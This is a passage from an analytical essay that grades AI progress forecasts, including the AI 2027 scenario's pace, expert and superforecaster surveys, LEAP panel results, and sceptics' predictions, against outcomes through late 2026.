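The authors set the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo thought it the most likely year. A forecaster's most likely year can be much earlier than their median, the date by which they give the event a 50% chance. Suppose someone gives human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the other 48% thinly over later years. Their most likely year is 2027, but their median is in 2029, and they see a 75% chance that human-level AI won't arrive by the end of 2027.

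Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 by the time the scenario came out. Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". He suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one in five chance that events would move at least that fast. Lifland gave about the same figure as his own estimate in a comment on *My AI predictions for 2027*, a more sceptical set of forecasts.

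Writing a story one step at a time also tends to make its timeline too short. Suppose a project has ten steps, and each has a 60% chance of taking one month and a 40% chance of taking three. A writer who picks the most likely duration for every step will have the project finish in ten months. On average it would take 18, and the chance of finishing in ten is below 1%.

So progress at 65% of the story's pace was a smaller forecasting error than it seems. If Kokotajlo expected the story's 2027 events in 2028, he thought roughly 27 months of the story would take 39, or 70% of its pace. Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman coder was 2030, compared with March 2027 in the story, which implies a pace below 40%. Progress was therefore about as fast as Kokotajlo had expected and much faster than Lifland had.

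In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project objects to articles in the Guardian and elsewhere that compared its old most likely year with a newer median, which made its views seem to have changed more than they had. The comparison is a mistake, but an easy one to make about a scenario with 2027 in its title, and the group admits it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently.

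### Turning dates into a pace

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated a pace of progress for each quantitative prediction. In the simplest case, this is the time the scenario allowed for an event divided by the time it actually took, which is the inverse of the delay factor. A pace of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast as the scenario predicted.

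When AI 2027 came out in April 2025, OpenAI was worth $300 billion. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June, about two months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after about six months, so its pace was 2 ÷ 6, or about 33%, of the predicted pace. (Lifland has since given the pace for valuation as 44%, so the authors' own calculation wasn't quite this simple.) The four-month delay produces a very low score because the prediction was only two months ahead. By the following spring, valuations had roughly caught up with the scenario.

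| Measure | In the scenario | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Well behind |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 | About 0.33 |
| Time horizon for coding, at 80% success | Two versions of the curve | Between the two | 0.66 or 1.04 |
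| Growth in computing power | Rapid | Mostly as predicted | Near 1 |
| Uplift in AI research | Growing from early 2025 | Started lower than the authors had thought | 0.17 |

AI 2027's clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. AI 2027 predicted that the top score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. At the end of the year it was 81%, still below the mid-year forecast. Respondents to the AI 2025 forecasting survey were also too optimistic about this benchmark. Its faulty checks may partly explain the misses, since they would hold scores down.

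The revenue forecast has continued to hold up well. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion a year in 2026. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $100 billion a year in July, so at least one of them had reached $50 billion with five months to go. Revenue is useful evidence because customers have to find AI worth paying for, though they may be paying for an assistant that does only part of a job.

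Uplift got by far the worst score, 0.17, but that figure is misleading. After the scenario came out, METR published a randomised trial in which open-source programmers took longer on tasks when allowed to use AI tools. Lifland and Kokotajlo then decided that they had overestimated uplift in early 2025, and that it had only reached their original starting estimate by the end of the year. Because the score measures growth from that overestimate, uplift could have risen as much as they predicted and still scored close to zero.

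Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. A plain average of all 15 gives a pace of 75%, and the median is 84%. For their overall figure, the authors averaged within each category first, so that computing power counted only once, and got between 58% and 66%. This method was less flattering but better, because it's easier to predict how many chips companies will buy than what AI will be able to do with them.

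In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note saying that the pace was nearer 75%, based on newer data. A fuller version in August gave a range of 70% to 90%, but the AI Futures Project had dropped some old predictions from it, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. Focusing on recent predictions makes sense, but removing the worst miss on a benchmark probably raised the total, so the improvement since February comes partly from grading a different set of predictions.

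### A mistake in the graph

There are two paces for time horizons because the authors had shared a graph of their expected growth in coding horizons with the wrong curve on it. Horizons had grown at 0.66 times the pace of that curve. The same growth was 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the authors' April 2025 model, chosen because it reached the superhuman coder in March 2027.

The 0.66 is probably the fairer score for the published prediction, since the graph was what people saw. The 1.04 is more useful for deciding whether to trust the model. Even with the mistake corrected, it isn't clear what the scenario implies for later horizons. For the end of 2026, the AI Futures Project gives a horizon of about three working weeks under the old model, and about a year under a newer model adjusted to match the same story. If the true figure is two months, AI will be far ahead of the first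 forecast and far behind the second.

### Predictions in words

Lifland and Kokotajlo found that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. The prediction about personal assistants was very good. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, but the product lost most of its users within months. Coding agents took off as predicted, and by September 2025 Claude Code had annualized revenue of more than $500 million. AI 2027 predicted that people would instruct these agents through office chat programs such as Slack, but this seems to have been less common than expected.

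Other predictions did worse. In the story, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors put the real gap between the top American companies at two months at most. They also predicted that the extreme chatbot incidents of 2023 and 2024 would not recur unless users provoked them. In July 2025 Musk's Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and it's unclear how far users were to blame. The authors had no sign of the merger of China's AI projects that the story predicted for mid-2026, but Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones, close to the six months in the story.

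The verdict "most are on schedule" is less impressive because some of these predictions were easy. Companies were already writing documents of rules for their models to follow when the scenario came out, as the authors admit. "Many companies find ways to fit AI agents into their workflows" would be hard to get wrong. The prediction about assistants is more impressive, since the authors expected them to exist but have few users, at a time when OpenAI was hoping for a hit.

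### How far can the pace be trusted?

Authors who grade themselves may be lenient without meaning to be. Lifland and Kokotajlo at least put every prediction and its grade in a public spreadsheet, so readers can redo the calculations. Early checks by other people had mixed results. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) found in July that agents were behind, though the scenario had covered only three and a half months by then. *Checking in on AI-2027*, from that autumn, judged that everything due in August had essentially happened by the end of September, which means four months of the scenario had taken five months, a pace of 0.8.

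The choice of measures is a bigger problem than lenient grading. The measures cover programming, AI research, computing power and money, but not whether AI can do ordinary office work. AI 2027 couldn't have predicted scores on the Remote Labor Index, which didn't exist yet. We can therefore learn a lot about the AI industry from the 75% pace, but very little about whether AI can do jobs such as accounting.

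The authors also use the pace to predict when the story's later events would happen. In the story, coding is fully automated at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, it would take 32 months, until about the end of 2027. At 75%, it would happen in mid-2027. Superintelligence takes 33 months in the story, but at 65% speed it would take about 51 and arrive in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then pushed the 65% estimates back to mid-2028 for coding and mid-2030 for superintelligence, because they expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly.

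This works only if the later steps run late by the same proportion as the early ones, which there's no strong reason to expect. In 2025, progress came from people building data centres and training models, much as it had in 2024, but in 2027 it is supposed to come from AI doing the research. If AI is poor at choosing experiments, progress could stay on schedule for two years and then stall. It could also speed up suddenly after a slow start, which is closer to what the authors believed by the end of 2026.

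### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

The authors have also published how their median forecasts changed. The table uses their strict definition of AGI, which requires AI to match or beat the best human experts at almost every kind of mental work. AI could do every digital task as well as an ordinary professional before it meets this stricter standard.

| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
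|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo made a forecast in November 2023 that is even closer to "all digital tasks". His median estimate was that AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote by 2027. This is a claim about capability, and he gave it only a 50% chance, so it commits him to much less than Musk's "I'd be surprised".

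Lifland's early medians were far too cautious, judging by his later views. In 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people who believed in them were more likely to go into AI. A year later he admitted he had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks, and he moved his median earlier by a decade.

Kokotajlo and Lifland both pushed their forecasts later during 2025. Lifland did so because of corrections to the model behind the scenario and METR's finding that AI had slowed programmers down. In early 2026, both moved their median forecasts for the "automated coder" earlier, Kokotajlo from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using it.

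They gave two main reasons. Time horizons were doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as they had thought. Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. With a doubling every four months, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings). So a fair part of his shift came from a new opinion about how capable an automated coder must be, and the rest came from measured progress.

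In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method that uses the speed-up that AI gives programmers at the leading companies, u, instead of a horizon. It assumes that u − 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo guessed that u was then 2, that u − 1 doubles every five months, and that a speed-up of 20 marks an automated coder. On those guesses, u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

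The starting value is the weak point. Anthropic's staff had estimated a speed-up of 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 makes the date about a year later. The authors' other two methods, which use time horizons and company revenue, gave similar dates. This reassured them somewhat, though they admitted that they might have favoured guesses that confirmed their existing beliefs. After weighing everything, Kokotajlo gave a median of November 2027 and Lifland gave January 2030. These dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The earlier dates didn't clearly assume this, so the latest shift is partly due to a change of definition.

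### November 2026

Three months later, METR estimated in a report that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic had said in a filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is also a doubling. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the study, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already.

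In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the report to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. This speedup, or uplift, had been the measure furthest behind in February. Their August forecasts had given a figure this high less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three.

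All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, again assuming no deliberate slowdown. A company with one would do better to rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The authors' full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's figure, gave a median of February 2027. Their estimates of the chance of AGI in the strict sense (AI that could automate all white-collar work) before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

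These forecasts rest on one report about one company, and the authors warned that they had written the update quickly. If the true speed-up was 1.3 instead of 2, most of the case for 2027 disappears. Their record also suggests some caution about the size of the change. Kokotajlo's median moved later several times in a row, then earlier several times in a row. A forecaster who fully accounts for each piece of news is as likely to move later as earlier at the next revision, so long runs in one direction can mean that the forecaster was reacting too slowly. A handful of revisions can't prove that, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, similarly complained that people responding to METR's report were mostly catching up with things they should have accepted months before. Mowshowitz thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat less likely than not.

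For office work, the crucial step is going from automating AI research to automating everything else. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR's report is no evidence about that step, because it covers only AI research. AI researchers can run an experiment and see whether a model improved. But getting better at law or management may require data that accumulates slowly, such as which contracts led to disputes, and faster research can't make the disputes happen sooner. Tadepalli also thought that extra computing power for experiments had probably caused some of the acceleration at Anthropic.

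The objection is strong against the 2027 date for all white-collar work but barely affects the forecast for AI research. The freelance projects provide some evidence against the objection. The best score on them more than doubled between July and November 2026, so while research at Anthropic was speeding up, for whatever reason, its models were also improving quickly at floor plans and animation. But those projects come with complete instructions, unlike most office work.

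## Surveys, forecasting panels and sceptics: who was too fast and who too slow

Most of the predictions discussed so far came from one person or a small team. Surveys and forecasting panels are a better test of calibration, because they ask hundreds of people the same questions and record the answers before anyone knows the outcome. Most of these forecasters underestimated AI's progress in maths and on benchmarks, as well as its revenue. Nobody can yet score their forecasts of when AI will do all human work, because the median dates range from 2030 to 2164.

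### Every task or every job?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a milestone it calls "high-level machine intelligence". It asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, which it calls "full automation of labor".

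The survey's forecast dates for machines beating people at every task and for machines being able to do every job were 69 years apart. Earlier surveys in the series had similar gaps. The two dates should be about the same, because jobs consist of tasks, and a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job.

| Survey | Median date for every task | Median date for every job |
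|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The researchers who answered about jobs had first considered several specific ones, including surgeon, and then tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. That probably made them picture the hardest cases. If the answer shifts by decades when the question says "occupation" instead of "task", the exact year deserves little weight.

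Question wording also affects survey forecasts. A survey can ask for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, or it can name a year and ask for the chance that the event happens by then. People's answers tend to imply later dates when the survey names the year.

Neither milestone quite matches "all digital tasks", because both include manual work. A researcher who thinks good robots won't arrive until 2047 might expect AI to do all office work much sooner.

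Between 2016 and 2022, the median date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved by only one year. It then moved 13 years closer in a little over a year, during which ChatGPT came out. If the researchers had anticipated progress, they would probably have moved their dates more gradually. Grace and colleagues themselves warn that expertise in AI doesn't make someone a skilled forecaster.

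A single median also hides how much the researchers disagreed. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the answers about tasks and jobs and suggests reporting two dates instead. By that method, the researchers gave a 20% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range conveys their uncertainty better than the single date of 2047.

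### A maths problem expected to last until 2054

The surveys are easier to score on smaller milestones, some of which AI has already reached. In 2023 the researchers expected AI to take 22 years, until 2045, to prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. They expected it to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium problems, a short list of famous questions with a $1 million prize each.

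More than 1,000 researchers took another survey in December 2024. According to Todd, their median date for solving such a problem was about 2054, even later than before.

In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the motion of fluids. That took 21 months, counting to publication, instead of roughly 29 years, a delay factor of 0.06. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems, so the milestone for publishable theorems came about 19 years early.

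A median doesn't show how surprised a forecaster should be, since someone with a median of 2054 may still have seen a decent chance of an early solution. Probabilities are more informative, and they were also too low:

- The median expert on one panel gave a 20% chance that AI would substantially help solve a very hard maths problem by 2030, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64.
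- Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027, for a score of 0.86. He calls this "woefully off".
- Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 38% chance in late 2025 that AI would solve the next Millennium problem, on a question set by isinlor (2020), in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* That scores 0.38.

All three would have scored better by answering 50%. The Metaculus question had no comparable time limit, though, so its better score doesn't mean its users foresaw the speed of progress.

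A smaller group on the same site came closer on timing than the researchers did. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) has a median of December 2035, and its forecasters gave a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. But there were only 17 forecasters. The question also only counts a proof that an AI produces independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes, which makes the date later.

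These are large errors about a task a person can do entirely at a computer. But proving theorems is only one kind of digital work, and a survey whose forecast for maths was 28 years too late could still be right, or too early, about managing a project.

### The superforecasters' worst subject

In 2022 the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. It recruited subject experts and superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions). Three years later the institute checked the forecasts whose deadlines had passed.

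The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. The experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. This is the only forecast that the AI Forecast Ledger has marked as a hit. The superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1.

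The forecasters did a little better on the other questions about AI benchmarks. Across four benchmark questions, including the Olympiad one, the superforecasters had given what happened an average chance of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Yet the two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions that had come due, most of which weren't about AI. Superforecasters often do well by assuming the world will change slowly, which may have hurt them on the AI questions.

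The institute now runs LEAP, a panel it has surveyed repeatedly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's first report, covers 339 experts, who spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, and the public expected 10%.

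One of LEAP's early results shows how easily a survey can go wrong. The survey asked panellists what they would say about AI progress when 2030 came, which is different from asking how likely rapid progress was. Wladawsky-Berger nevertheless reports that the average expert saw only a 23% chance of the world matching a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030.

An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate could still answer 23% for rapid progress, because they expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Another expert could give the same answer for a different reason. After readers complained, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

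### Forecasts against results

A third group of forecasters took the AI 2025 survey, run by the website AI Digest. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, there were 421 of them, and most heard about the survey through the site's newsletter and posts on X. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. The group was unusually bullish. Half expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030, 17 years before the researchers' median.

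| Measure | Who forecast it | Forecast | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths), end of 2025 | AI 2025 survey | 40% | 40.7% | Right |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Far too slow |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI 2025 survey | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| OSWorld (original version), end of 2025 | AI 2025 survey | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
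| Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | AI 2025 survey | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 | Too slow, unless progress stopped |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI 2025 survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too slow |
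| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most LEAP forecasters | 4% | 5.7% | Slightly too slow |

The accuracy of FrontierMath forecasts depended heavily on who made them. The AI 2025 forecasters were almost exactly right about the score at the end of 2025. In August of that year Todd, who was more bullish than most of the LEAP panel, forecast that the score would be lower than that a year later. He also expected AI to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but it had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. The AI 2025 forecasters had some help, though, because around the time their survey opened OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

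A model nearly reached the LEAP panel's end-of-year forecast, an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours, before the survey had even closed. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best model's 80% time horizon was about an hour and a half. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had forecast six hours by the end of the year, which still looked about right in October.

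The same panel's experts gave a median forecast of 2030 for when the figure would reach eight hours, and its superforecasters said 2028. If the figure doubled every six months, which is slower than its recent pace, it would reach eight hours around January 2027 (log₂(8/3.1) ≈ 1.4 doublings), so the superforecasters were closer to the trend than the experts on this question.

SWE-bench Verified is the main exception in the table. Its faulty checks may have lowered scores, but Epoch AI doubts that this explains why they fell short of the forecast, because at least one model had solved 87% of the problems. Individual enthusiasts overestimated progress by more. One person on X expected AI to score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025. The best score was 37.2%, according to *2025 in AI predictions*.

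Revenue was the biggest surprise for the AI 2025 forecasters. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

The survey also had a few yes-or-no questions, which allow a check on calibration. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models' cybersecurity abilities, 65% for their ability to act autonomously and 30% for their usefulness in making weapons such as biological ones. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score is 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% every time, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone's calibration.

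Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 did slightly worse on the survey than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily have been chance. So a good record of predicting benchmark scores a year ahead is little reason to trust someone's date for full automation. People who agree that AI will score 80% on a test can still disagree completely about whether that will let it do anyone's job.

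### 2050, 2047 and the small print

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) includes the question closest to "all digital tasks" from any of these panels. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. Running the system can cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

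Those medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts gave about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). For 2065, they gave a 75% chance with the assumption, or 60% without it, so their overall chance probably reaches 50% around 2057. This date is rough because the published figures are medians of many people's separate answers.

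The definition is also much harder to meet than most short-deadline predictions. An AI that did every kind of office work as well as an ordinary professional would satisfy Musk's prediction, but it would not outperform the best tenth of lawyers. The question is also about when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which might be some time after AGI first exists. But the definition is laxer than "all" in one respect, because it allows AI to fail at up to a tenth of the tasks in each job.

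The panel's short-term record suggests that 2050 is too late a date. The experts also answered before OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes solution and before the best score on the freelance projects rose from about a sixth to two-fifths. But their short-term errors were mostly about tests and revenue, and nobody has yet been able to check their forecasts for whole occupations. A date in the 2030s or 2040s would be consistent with everything in the table above.

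The panel has slowly raised its estimate of AI's importance. The institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters, who had underestimated AI more, raised their average about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

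### Todd's six to eighteen months

Todd's October 2026 review of 18 months of forecasts found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's rule is that if these leaders said something would happen in six months, people should have expected it in six to 18 months.

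Todd isn't a neutral judge. In March 2025 he argued in an article that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and people accused him of falling for company hype. A finding that nearly everyone was too cautious helps his side of that argument. But he publishes his own bad misses, including the 7% on maths, and he says that two of his five formal forecasts fell outside his stated range, both because they were too slow.

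His choice of questions matters more than his motives, because most of the questions are about benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, where progress was unusually fast. The questions also aren't independent. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. It did, which made a whole set of forecasts too low. Because these misses share a cause, they are much weaker evidence of bad forecasting than the same number of unrelated misses would be.

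The cautious forecasters did well on employment and economic output. Todd and most others had expected no large effect on either by late 2026, and there was none.

One of the revenue results needs a second look because a company's reported revenue depends partly on how it counts sales made through partners. If a stricter count took $20 billion off the July total for OpenAI and Anthropic, would the superforecasters' end-of-year forecast of $90 billion for the two companies still be too low?

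A stricter count would lower the July total to $80 billion, $10 billion below the forecasters' figure, but the companies would probably still have made up the difference in the five months left. Todd puts Anthropic's revenue alone at around $65 billion in September. The stricter count would hurt Todd's own forecast more, since he predicted $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

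A subtler problem with the rule about company leaders is that Todd's review covered only 18 months, so the delays he could observe were bound to be fairly short. A six-month prediction that took three years to come true would still have been unresolved when the review ended. Amodei's claim about code fits the rule if it refers to Anthropic, where AI was writing over 80% of merged code after 14 months, but probably not if it refers to all programmers.

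The rule allows up to three times as long as the leader said. Stretching it to cover longer predictions gives these dates:

| Prediction | Time allowed | Three times as long ends in | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt: AI replaces most programmers | 12 months | April 2028 | Not met |
| Musk: AI can do anything a person can do at a computer | 11 months | November 2028 | Not met |
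| Musk: AI smarter than any one human | 21 months | July 2029 | Not met |
| Suleyman: AI turns $100,000 into $1 million | 24 months | July 2029 | Not met |

None of these dates has arrived, so the rule hasn't yet been tested on anything like full automation. The only prediction old enough to check is Simon's, which gave a deadline of twenty years. Even tripled, that deadline passed in 2020 without the prediction coming true. Todd's rule is about people running AI companies in 2025, so Simon's prediction isn't a fair test of it, but it does show that tripling a deadline isn't always enough.

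Todd also names AI 2027 as one of the most accurate forecasts, though the scenario's boldest claims are all about 2027.

### Ed Zitron's dying companies

Many sceptics made dated predictions too, and the most popular of them, Ed Zitron, has a terrible record. He runs a public relations firm and writes a newsletter with more than 80,000 subscribers, according to a *Wired* profile quoted in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026). In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked Zitron's forecasts against what happened.

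| Zitron's prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Meta is a dying company (November 2024) | Revenue grew 22% in 2025, to $201 billion |
| Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot is absurd | Gemini reached 750 million |
| Cursor, the programming company, couldn't plausibly sell for $10 billion | It sold for $60 billion |
| The AI bubble will pop by the end of June 2026 | It didn't |

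Zitron has also said repeatedly that AI isn't improving. In January 2026 he said models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". Over that year, the best score on OSWorld rose from 24.5% to 72.6%.

Luu tried to choose the predictions fairly by having ChatGPT list them, without asking for good or bad ones, and then reading the original posts. A post on a pro-AI forum prompted the review, but Luu threw out one of the predictions it counted as wrong. The post said Zitron had predicted that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. He had actually predicted that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money.

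Luu didn't count that as a hit for Zitron either, because a company that spends more than it earns has to do one or the other. This is the right decision, since easy predictions can hide bad ones. A forecaster who gives a 99% chance to each of 100 events, 99 of them near-certain, gets an excellent average Brier score of 0.01 if only the near-certain ones happen. That score doesn't measure how well the forecaster does on questions people disagree about.

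Luu also thinks Zitron is wildly overconfident, and treats some of his statements as if he had given odds of a million to one. Zitron said, for example, that Google should fire its chief executive over the Gemini target. But Zitron never gave a probability, so we can't calculate a Brier score for him, and angry writers exaggerate. It's fair to say he was wrong about things he presented as obvious.

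Some of his arguments are still unsettled. A reader quoted by Tsai defends him by arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic may never earn enough to pay for the computing power they have ordered, and that managers often push AI on staff without knowing what it's good for. Either could be true even if AI keeps getting better.

Luu compares Zitron to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who kept predicting extremely fast progress and moved the date each time it didn't come. Someone who keeps predicting that AI progress is about to stop can also keep moving the date. Luu found few predictions by Zitron from after November 2025 that anyone could check yet.

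### Gary Marcus and the million-dollar bets

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised language models for years, has a better record. In 2024 he offered to bet Musk a million dollars that AI would not be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025. Musk didn't respond, and Marcus would have won.

At the end of August 2026, Musk wrote that AI would be able to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) offered the same bet and complained that Musk had quietly moved the date back by two years. The complaint is fair, although the new claim, unlike the earlier one, covers only digital work. The new claim also sets a higher standard than Musk's February prediction about computer work, but allows another year.

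Rejecting Musk's dates doesn't take much skill, though. People have predicted since 1960 that AI would do all computer work by a given date, and every prediction whose date has passed was wrong. Someone who always answered "no" would have a perfect record on those predictions without knowing anything about AI. Claims that could have gone either way are a better test of a sceptic's judgement.

Marcus did badly on one of those. According to Todd, Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast of rapid progress in mathematics "pure fantasy". Within 15 months OpenAI had published the Navier–Stokes solution and AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

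Marcus has also committed himself to a checkable list of ten challenges for AI to meet by the end of 2027, which he discussed with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, at the end of 2024. An ordinary person could manage some of them, while others would take someone exceptional. In early September 2026 Marcus put the number AI had met at "approximately zero". That was his own count, made shortly before the Navier–Stokes result, and he is not a neutral judge. He also argued that AI still makes things up and can't write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer prize. Making things up is a serious obstacle to leaving AI unsupervised in an office, but very few office workers could write such a novel either.

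## Why forecasts of full automation run late while forecasts of test scores run early

In 2025 and 2026, forecasting panels underestimated AI's performance on most tests, while Amodei, Schmidt and Musk predicted automation too early. Both groups were watching the same models, so neither hype nor ignorance alone can explain both errors.

The difference is partly because the two kinds of forecast predict different things. A test score is an average, so it rises whenever AI gets better at anything in the test, while full automation depends on whatever AI does worst. If AI did nine of an office's ten kinds of work perfectly and couldn't do the tenth at all, it would average 90%, but the office would still need someone to do the tenth.

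### One curve, two mistakes

Results on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index show how the same progress could mislead both groups of forecasters. The best score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months, a gain of only 13 percentage points. But the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) rose sevenfold, from 1:39 to about 1:5.

Scores on a test often follow an S-shaped curve, because a few tasks are very easy, a few are very hard and most are in between. On one common version of that curve, the odds grow by the same factor every month, so their logarithm rises in a straight line. For a success rate p,

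log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The table extends the rise on the freelance projects both ways.

| Score | Months after July 2026, steady log-odds | Months after July 2026, steady percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 21 |
| 95% | 19 | 48 |
| 99% | 25 | 50 |

This is arithmetic on two scores, not a forecast. The scores aren't properly comparable because the scaffold improved between them and the spending limit per project rose from $30, according to Scale AI, to $150 for the best model. If the better scaffold and higher limit alone would have lifted the first score to 4%, the log-odds line would reach 99% after 33 months instead of 25. Graders might also never pass 99% of anyone's work, even a good freelancer's.

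The line only roughly matches later scores. In October the line was at about 28%, but the best score on the Scale Labs leaderboard was 21.25%. In November the line was at 34%, and Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

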